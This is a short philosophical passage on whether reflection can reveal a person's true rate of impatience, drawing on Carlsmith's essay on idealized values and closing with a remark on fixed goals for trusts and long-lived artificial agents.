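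Even for Iris alone, reflection may not produce a single answer. Perhaps she would keep her 2 per cent if she spent years among musicians and lose it if she spent them among actuaries. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that people cannot forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they must actively create themselves, often here and now. On this view, Iris cannot discover her true rate of impatience and has to decide what sort of person to be. If she put off every pleasure until she had thought about it enough, she would keep waiting, like the owner of the wine that always improves.

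Someone who writes a trust's charter, or sets the goals of an artificial agent meant to last for centuries, makes this decision for a successor. If the charter or goals cannot change, the successor may never have the chance to reflect on it.
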